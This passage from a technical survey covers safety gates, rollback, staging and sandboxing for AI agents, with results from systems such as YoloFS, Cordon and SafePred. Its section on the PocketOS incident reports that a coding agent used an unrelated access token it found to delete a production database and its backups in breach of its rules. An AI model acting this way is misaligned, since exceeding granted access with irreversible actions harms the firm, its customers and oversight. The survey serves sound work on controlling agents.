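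The second row of the table is limited evidence against gates. The blocking model had only 4 billion parameters, and the system blocked every action for which the model failed to return a usable answer. The benchmark also measures only whether the work gets done, not harm to third parties, where a gate would matter most. In addition, the checklist gives the agent a reliable monitor, whereas an office assistant that pays the wrong supplier may not find out for weeks.

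*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* gives more of the control to a reviewer. The agent can ask to go back, but a separate call to the same model decides whether it should. The reviewer also inspects the work at intervals, sooner if the last inspection looked worrying. If it decides on a rollback, the system first narrows the search to a range of steps from $l$ to $u$ that probably contains the error. Within that range it aims for the latest checkpoint that would remove the cause of the failure:

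$$r^{*}=\max\{\,i\in[l,u] : \text{restoring checkpoint } i \text{ removes the cause}\,\}.$$

The system rolls back to the point just before the problem began. Going back further would discard good work, and stopping later would leave the problem in place. The system then carries over a record of the goal, what the agent has learned about its environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. It leaves out claims about the current state, which the rollback may have made false. For example, an assistant that still believed it had corrected the supplier's record might not correct it again.

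The study used three benchmarks: simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and research questions that require tools (GAIA).

| Model | Best other method, average success | With rollback and reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 43.91% | 47.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.86% | 69.43% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.50% | 76.54% |

The method had the highest success rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, where it scored 50.66 percent and an agent that only reflected on its mistakes scored 52.63. On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, the success rate was 76.75 percent with both reflection and rollback, 70.48 with reflection alone and 69.37 with rollback alone. With a fixed inspection schedule, the agent rolled back more often but succeeded in only 69 percent of tasks.

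Household and science simulations suit rollback because the program can reset the whole world. Outside a simulation, rollback is much more limited. AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace, so it cannot undo a network request or a call to an outside service. It also skips workspace files that hold secrets, so if the agent overwrites a file of passwords, rewinding does not restore it.

Resuming from a checkpoint can also repeat an external effect, such as a payment, because the restored agent may issue the same request again in slightly different words.

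A gate should therefore keep its records when the agent rolls back. Suppose the assistant reads the salary file, gets stuck and returns to a checkpoint from before the read. If the gate's automaton also returns to "no file read", it will allow the next email, even though the assistant's note to itself may contain a salary. Likewise, a running total of the day's payments must include payments from the abandoned attempt, because that money has already been sent.

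*Always-On Agents* distinguishes three meanings of rollback: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world. The last is the rarest in the research that the survey covers, partly because the system has to record, when it acts, which information led to the action and how to reverse it. Without that record, nobody can look this up later. The survey counts research papers, so it doesn't measure how many commercial services offer an undo.

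### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. It kept its live database with the hosting company Railway. On 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor was doing a routine job in PocketOS's test environment. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

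The volume held the live database. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. The company's most recent usable copy was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

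Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and says PocketOS worked from the old backup until Railway recovered the data after two days. Crane's post, written a little over 30 hours after the deletion, says customers were working again, with large gaps in their data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

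Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both put the repair at 30 minutes once they were in touch, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane had posted a public message to Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, so detection and restoration together could have taken less than an hour. Most of the two days went to reaching someone who knew that a copy existed and could restore it, and $t_{\text{recover}}$ has to include that wait.

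### What each account establishes

Crane is the best source for what happened to the company and its customers, and for the token's purpose, which was to add and remove web domains. But Crane wrote before the recovery, so the statement that three months of bookings were gone reflects what the company mistakenly believed that weekend.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Only Railway, as the host, could know how its systems had handled the request and which copies survived, but it also had a commercial reason to reassure customers. Abdelwahab confirms that deletions through Railway's API took effect immediately, while those made through its website could be undone for 48 hours. The deletion made the backups "look unavailable", and Railway separately keeps disaster recovery copies at another site. It is unclear from either side's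 account which copy the restored data came from.

Crane maintains that every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. They agree that the token in question could do far more than its job required.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and that it had broken its rules. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation without access to what produced its action. The rule it quoted also concerned destructive Git commands, not storage volumes. The explanation does support Crane's point that the agent's instructions included such a rule and that it didn't stop the deletion.

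### Keeping the undo window out of the agent's reach

Railway changed its API within days. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), volumes deleted through the API can now be recovered for 48 hours, as on the website. Previously, there was no way to recover them. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the backups too. Under the new rules, the agent could still have made the same call in April, but PocketOS could have reversed it without having to reach anyone at Railway.

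The old arrangement failed because a single request deleted both the data and the customer's means of recovering it. PocketOS could not reverse the deletion until someone at Railway with access to another copy stepped in. An undo window protects against an agent only if the agent can't override it. The copy has to be stored where the agent's credentials can't delete it, and a 48-hour delay helps little if the same token can shorten the delay or empty the bin.

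AgentRewind has the same problem on a smaller scale. It keeps its snapshots outside the workspace, which protects them from ordinary edits, but an agent that can run any command on the machine could still delete them unless permissions or a container prevent it.

A 48-hour recovery window is too short if an agent deletes a volume on a Friday afternoon and nobody notices until Monday morning. But a longer window causes problems when the company wants the data deleted. If a customer asks for their personal data to be erased, the company must also erase every copy it kept for undoing mistakes.

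## Sandboxes and staged effects

*Staging* postpones an action's effect so that someone can check the action first, whereas rollback repairs the effect afterward. The system carries out a staged action on a copy or puts it in a queue. The action takes real effect at the *commit*, and until then the company can drop it with little loss.

In the example of the "temporary" folder that is really a link to shared results, the delete command itself doesn't reveal the damage. If the command first runs on a copy of the disk, the shared results disappear from the copy and a simple comparison finds them missing. A check that needs the outcome of the deletion can then run before the real deletion. If $u$ is the prefix so far, $a$ the proposed action and $o$ its outcome on the copy, the gate's decision changes from

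$$\text{decide}(u,a)\qquad\text{to}\qquad\text{decide}(u,a,o).$$

Copying only the folder wouldn't be enough here, because the link inside the copy would still lead to the real files. The three main designs differ in where $o$ comes from, and queueing doesn't use $o$.

| | Emulation | Running on a copy | Queueing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The action and a description of the current state | The action and a copy of the files | Each external action the task proposes |
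| What the check can use | A predicted outcome | The actual outcome on the copy | The whole task, including later steps |
| What happens after approval | The action runs for real | The changes replace the originals | The queued actions go out |
| Typical failure | The prediction is wrong | The copy differs from the original | The agent needs a reply before it can go on |

### Rehearsing an action in an emulated environment

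ToolEmu (2024), an early example of emulation, uses a language model to generate the replies that an agent's tools would have given, so an agent can "transfer" money without any money moving. According to *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), it has 144 test cases covering 36 sets of tools and nine types of risk. The user's instructions are harmless but incomplete, and the emulator sets up situations in which a careless assumption would do damage.

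Some of the failures ToolEmu finds aren't genuine. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a false positive rate of 31.2 percent. ToolEmu also tests an agent before deployment, a use that *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends, and passing that test doesn't mean that any particular payment the agent makes later has been checked.

Newer systems predict the outcome of each action while the agent works. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) distinguishes between simulating several possible actions to choose the best and screening an action the agent has already proposed. Screening is a gate that allows or blocks the action based on its predicted outcome.

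Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built such a gate, SafePred, for agents that operate a computer. In their example, an agent gets a project running by changing the computer's main version of Python, but this breaks other software that needs the old version, and the repair may require reinstalling the system. SafePred uses a language model to predict the immediate and longer-term effects of a proposed action and compare them with a written policy. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and proposes something else.

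With GPT-4o as the agent, SafePred raised the share of tasks that complied with the policy from 87 to 99 percent on the OS-Harm benchmark and from 54.8 to 97.6 percent on the WASP benchmark. Much of this gain didn't depend on predicting the future, since a guard without such predictions reached 93.0 and 92.9 percent. In a separate test on individual actions, SafePred classified 90.6 percent correctly, compared with 89.5 percent for the guard without predictions, and wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of the safe actions. Weaker models made worse predictions, partly because they often classified reasonable exploration as risky.

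*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models can emulate a tool. Seven models were given the current state of a simulated system, a tool call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and the resulting state. They got the state right at least 99 percent of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10 to 23 percent of the time when it changed something, or 19 to 25 percent with reasoning switched on.

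That scoring is stricter than a safety check needs to be. A slightly wrong timestamp counts as a failure, and for calls with three or more changes, 23 to 28 percent of the failures involved values that exist only once the tool runs. But the models also tended to leave out side effects. When one of these calls should have added a new item, such as a log record, the failed predictions omitted it 68 to 79 percent of the time. Four of the models often predicted the right reply but the wrong state, so checking only the reply would have missed the error. The models tested, such as GPT-5.4, are no longer the strongest.

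One remedy is to limit how much the emulator has to invent. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a person specifies the result of each action in advance and the model only applies those rules. But this emulator can't reveal a side effect that the person didn't think of. Based on tests in small synthetic environments, *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) recommends programming in the known effects of actions instead of having the predictor learn them.

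How the agent uses the predictions also matters. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that an agent that searches for the action with the best predicted outcome may choose one whose prediction is too optimistic. Leaving the rehearsal to the agent is also risky. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave agents a simulator that they could consult before acting and found that they failed to make effective use of it. Rehearsing every action, however, takes a lot of computation when a large language model makes the predictions, so *DreamGuard* (2026) uses a much smaller model.

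Even an excellent emulator would miss the link in the "temporary" folder if its description of the disk left the link out. Emulation can help a gate make better use of the facts it has, but emulation can't observe new ones.

### Running the action on a copy

A copy can reveal facts that nobody thought to describe. Zhong and colleagues, who also collected the incident reports on file damage, designed the YoloFS filesystem for this purpose.

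1. The agent runs a command as usual, but every file operation passes through YoloFS. Changes go into a separate store. The agent sees the changed files, while the originals stay as they were.
2. After the command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else.
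4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

YoloFS covers the whole filesystem, so a link can't lead a command out of the staged area. It copies an existing file only when the agent opens it for writing, and renaming a large file requires no copy.

Staging can't undo a read, because an agent that has read a password still has it after its changes are discarded. YoloFS therefore lets the user allow or deny access to each path in advance, or be asked when the agent tries to open it. If the user chooses to be asked, the command waits for an answer, and YoloFS denies access if none comes in time. Suppose a routine-looking build command runs a script, hidden in a software package, that tries to copy the user's login key. YoloFS would then ask the user about the key file before the script could read it.

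Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code-checking program that deleted source files. They used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gave it no hint to look for damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code prevented the damage in one task, by asking the user first. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and rolled it back in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the harmful changes as normal. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original.

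The changes in those three tasks were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. The experiment didn't include real users, so it doesn't show whether they would have. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes a missing file easy to spot. A list of several hundred changes would be much harder to review.

Claude Code succeeded on 99 percent of 112 routine file tasks with YoloFS and 98 percent without it. With YoloFS, the user had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9. OpenAI's Codex, which runs commands in a restricted environment and asks before leaving it, also averaged 0.4 and completed every task. In a realistic programming workload, YoloFS was about as fast as an ordinary Linux filesystem, except that committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds.

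YoloFS stages only files. If a command also sends an email or changes a database on another company's server, discarding the staged files doesn't undo those effects.

### Queueing external effects until the task is complete

A sandbox can't include a copy of the customer who will receive an email, but a system can delay sending it. *Atomix* (2026) describes a system that treats effects in three ways. It carries out reversible effects immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. It defers changes to local files and memory until the commit. For emails, bank transfers and physical actions, it holds the call and tells the agent that the action is "queued", so the agent isn't misled into thinking the action has succeeded.

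*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes local changes in a copy, holds external ones in a queue, and checks the whole task before either takes effect. In its example, an agent investigating a computer outage reads logs that happen to contain a secret access key, summarises them, writes a note on how to fix the problem and prepares a message for the staff chat. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the message may pass on the key in a form that a search for its exact text won't find.

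Cordon treats the task as one *semantic transaction*,

$$T=\langle \textit{scope},\ \textit{intents},\ R,\ W,\ D,\ E,\ O,\ G,\ A,\ \textit{status}\rangle.$$

| Part | Contents | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *scope*, *intents* | The task and the operations requested for it | Investigate the outage |
| $R$, $O$ | What the agent read, and the results it got or derived | The logs and the summary |
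| $G$ | Which results influenced which later results and actions | Logs → summary → message |
| $W$, $D$ | Local writes and deletions | The note |
| $E$ | External effects waiting to go out | The message |
| $A$ | The agent's authority and any approvals it needs | Permission to post in that chat |
| *status* | Active, validating, committed, aborted or compensated | Active |

Cordon puts local writes and deletions into a *shadow state*, a separate view of the files that the agent can work with and Cordon can discard. It puts external actions into an *outbox*. Each entry records the destination, the content, the results it came from and whether it still needs approval. Each entry also has an identifying key, so a retry after a crash doesn't send the same action twice.

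The transaction may commit only under these conditions:

$$\text{commit}(T)\Rightarrow \text{valid}(T,C_t)\land\text{staged}(E)\land\text{recoverable}(W,D).$$

$C_t$ stands for the current user intent, agent authority and policy. A valid transaction must follow several rules. Secrets and anything derived from them must not reach an unauthorised destination. Untrusted text may not justify a change to a sensitive file unless the current policy permits it. A person's approval covers one action, one destination and a limited time, so approval to message the staff chat today isn't permission to message a customer tomorrow. The other two conditions are that no external effect has gone out yet and that Cordon can still discard the local changes.

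If the transaction passes, Cordon moves the local changes into the real files and releases the approved actions in the outbox. If it fails, Cordon discards both.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each with a harmful effect that depended on several steps. An agent without protection committed the harmful effect in all 45. Controls modelled on existing defences, such as command filters and output scanners, prevented it in 14, missed it in 26 and detected it only after the commit in 5. Cordon stopped it before the commit in all 45.

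The perfect score calls for some caution because Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around the kinds of multi-step risk that Cordon's rules address, and compared Cordon with their own versions of other defences. Every workflow was harmful, so the test can't be used to measure how often Cordon blocks harmless work. The evidence on harmless work comes from parts of two standard benchmarks. On τ-bench, which covers customer service, the success rate was 90.0 percent with Cordon and 87.5 percent without it. On Terminal-Bench, it was 100 percent either way.

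The table shows the costs on the 45 harmful workflows under different ways of answering approval requests.

| | Mean time per task | Approval requests | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Cordon | 25.55 s | 0 | 1.89 million |
| Approve every request | 31.35 s | 45 | 1.36 million |
| Reject risky requests | 23.64 s | 36 | 1.42 million |
| Mixed answers | 31.12 s | 40 | 1.45 million |

With Cordon, tasks took about 23 percent longer when every request was approved and 7.5 percent less time when risky requests were rejected. Excluding the wait for approval, tasks took 24.6 to 27.9 percent less time with Cordon than without it. But the savings came from ending harmful tasks early, so a company shouldn't expect them on ordinary work. The figures imply that approving every request took only about 12 or 13 seconds per task, but a task may wait for hours if the manager is in a meeting.

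### Pay and confirm with a reserved payment

A gate that must answer immediately cannot enforce the pay-and-confirm rule, and holding the payment would leave the company and the bank waiting for each other. Staging can resolve this if the payment has two parts. Suppose the bank can first *reserve* €400 (set it aside) and later *capture* it (transfer it), and that the supplier now sends the confirm instead of the bank.

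| Step | Supplier confirms on seeing the reservation | Supplier confirms only after receiving the money |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant proposes to pay €400 | The bank reserves €400 | The bank reserves €400 |
| 2. The supplier learns of the reservation | The supplier sends a confirm | The supplier waits |
| 3. The system decides | It captures the money | It captures without a confirm, or lets the reservation lapse |

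In the middle column, staging makes it possible again to hold the payment. It also replaces the original liveness property with a safety property, "no capture before a confirm", which an ordinary gate can enforce by blocking the capture.

If the reservation lapses after seven days and the confirmation arrives on the eighth, the system drops a payment that would have met the original rule. The reservation is also a real effect, since the company can't spend that €400 in the meantime, though releasing the money reverses it.

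In the right-hand column, the company and the supplier still wait for each other. An emulated supplier could confirm immediately, but that would be no evidence that the real one will. The company must either risk paying before the real supplier confirms or not pay.

More generally, staging works for an effect under two conditions. The system must be able to delay the effect without spoiling it, and until the commit, the agent must be able to get the result from somewhere else, such as the copy, or continue without it.

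| Action | Can the effect wait? | Where does the result come from? | Can it be staged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a shared document | Yes | The copy | Yes |
| Tell a customer that an order has shipped | Yes, for a while | The agent doesn't need one | Yes |
| Ask a supplier for a price | Yes | Only the supplier | Not if the task needs the answer |
| Read the salary file | Not if the task needs the contents | Reading the file is itself the effect | No |
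| Enter a login code that expires in 30 seconds | No | The real website | No |

The company can sometimes get around the problem in the third row by splitting the task. It checks and sends the question, then starts a new transaction when the price arrives. However, the company can't undo what it sends at each split, and the first check can't cover what the assistant will do with the answer.

### When the copy differs from the real system

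Copying everything is slow, so designers leave things out. When Cordon runs commands on a copy, it omits folders that change often, such as the one holding a project's version history, and turns network access off by default. A command that needs the history may fail on the copy even though it would work in reality. Missing a harmful command is more dangerous. For example, a script that can't reach the network may stop before its harmful step, so the comparison finds nothing wrong.

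Artificial test environments may make agents look safer than they are. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* finds that measured rates of unsafe behaviour are consistently higher in more realistic environments than in less realistic ones that test similar risks. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so realism may not explain the whole gap.

### Changes between the check and the commit

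Even an exact copy goes out of date. Suppose the system checks a payment at 10:00 and a manager approves it at 16:00. If the supplier closes its account at noon, the result of the check is no longer correct when the payment is committed. Computer security calls this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a web page changes between the moment an agent looks at it and the moment the agent acts. In one test, the user asks the agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows $500 when the agent looks, then changes to $700 while the agent is deciding what to do. In another, an advertisement appears over the button the agent is about to click. Jiang and colleagues tested 10 open-source agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites, and every agent failed on at least one type of change.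 Agents that select a page element by name, instead of clicking at a position on the screen, often coped with moving buttons but not with changing prices.

Their remedy is to record changes to the page while the agent plans, and to check that record just before the agent acts. If anything relevant has changed, the system cancels the action and alerts the user. This cuts the gap from seconds to around a tenth of a second, but some gap remains because a browser offers no way to freeze a page. On a busy page, the system may also cancel actions because of changes that don't matter.

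The problem also occurs outside browsers. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) tested agents on 66 tasks. Combining three countermeasures, one of which merges the check and the action into a single tool, reduced the share of runs with such a vulnerability only from 12 to 8 percent. There is still little research on this. A July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists just two papers on it.

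Staging can make the problem worse, because it deliberately puts time between the check and the effect. The best solution is a conditional commit, in which the system that holds the data makes the change only if nothing relevant has changed since the check:

$$\text{commit at } t_2 \text{ only if } \text{version}(t_2)=\text{version}(t_1),$$

where $t_1$ is the time of the check. The comparison and the change must happen as one step, so that nothing can come between them. A database can often do this. An ordinary email system can't make delivery depend on whether the recipient still works for the customer.

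### Waiting, and the commit itself

Other people can't use the assistant's work while it is staged. If the assistant spends the afternoon updating price lists, the sales team keeps quoting the old prices until the commit. If a salesperson edits one of the lists in the meantime, someone has to reconcile the two versions. Locking the lists would prevent the conflict but stop the sales team from working with them. A company can commit more often to shorten the wait, but then each check covers less of the task.

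The commit is also an action, and it is irreversible if it sends an email or captures a payment. It therefore needs a gate, which can allow a harmful commit or block a safe one. This gate has better information than one that examines each proposal separately, since it can use the outcome on the copy and the rest of the task. But it may have to judge dozens of changes at once, and in three of the YoloFS tasks the agent read a list that included the damage and still judged it normal.

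A commit with several external effects can also stop halfway, because Cordon can apply its local changes in a single step but has to send external actions one at a time. After a crash, it doesn't resend an action that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. The order of release matters too. If the outbox holds a payment and an email announcing it, the payment should go first so that the system can still hold back the email if the payment fails.
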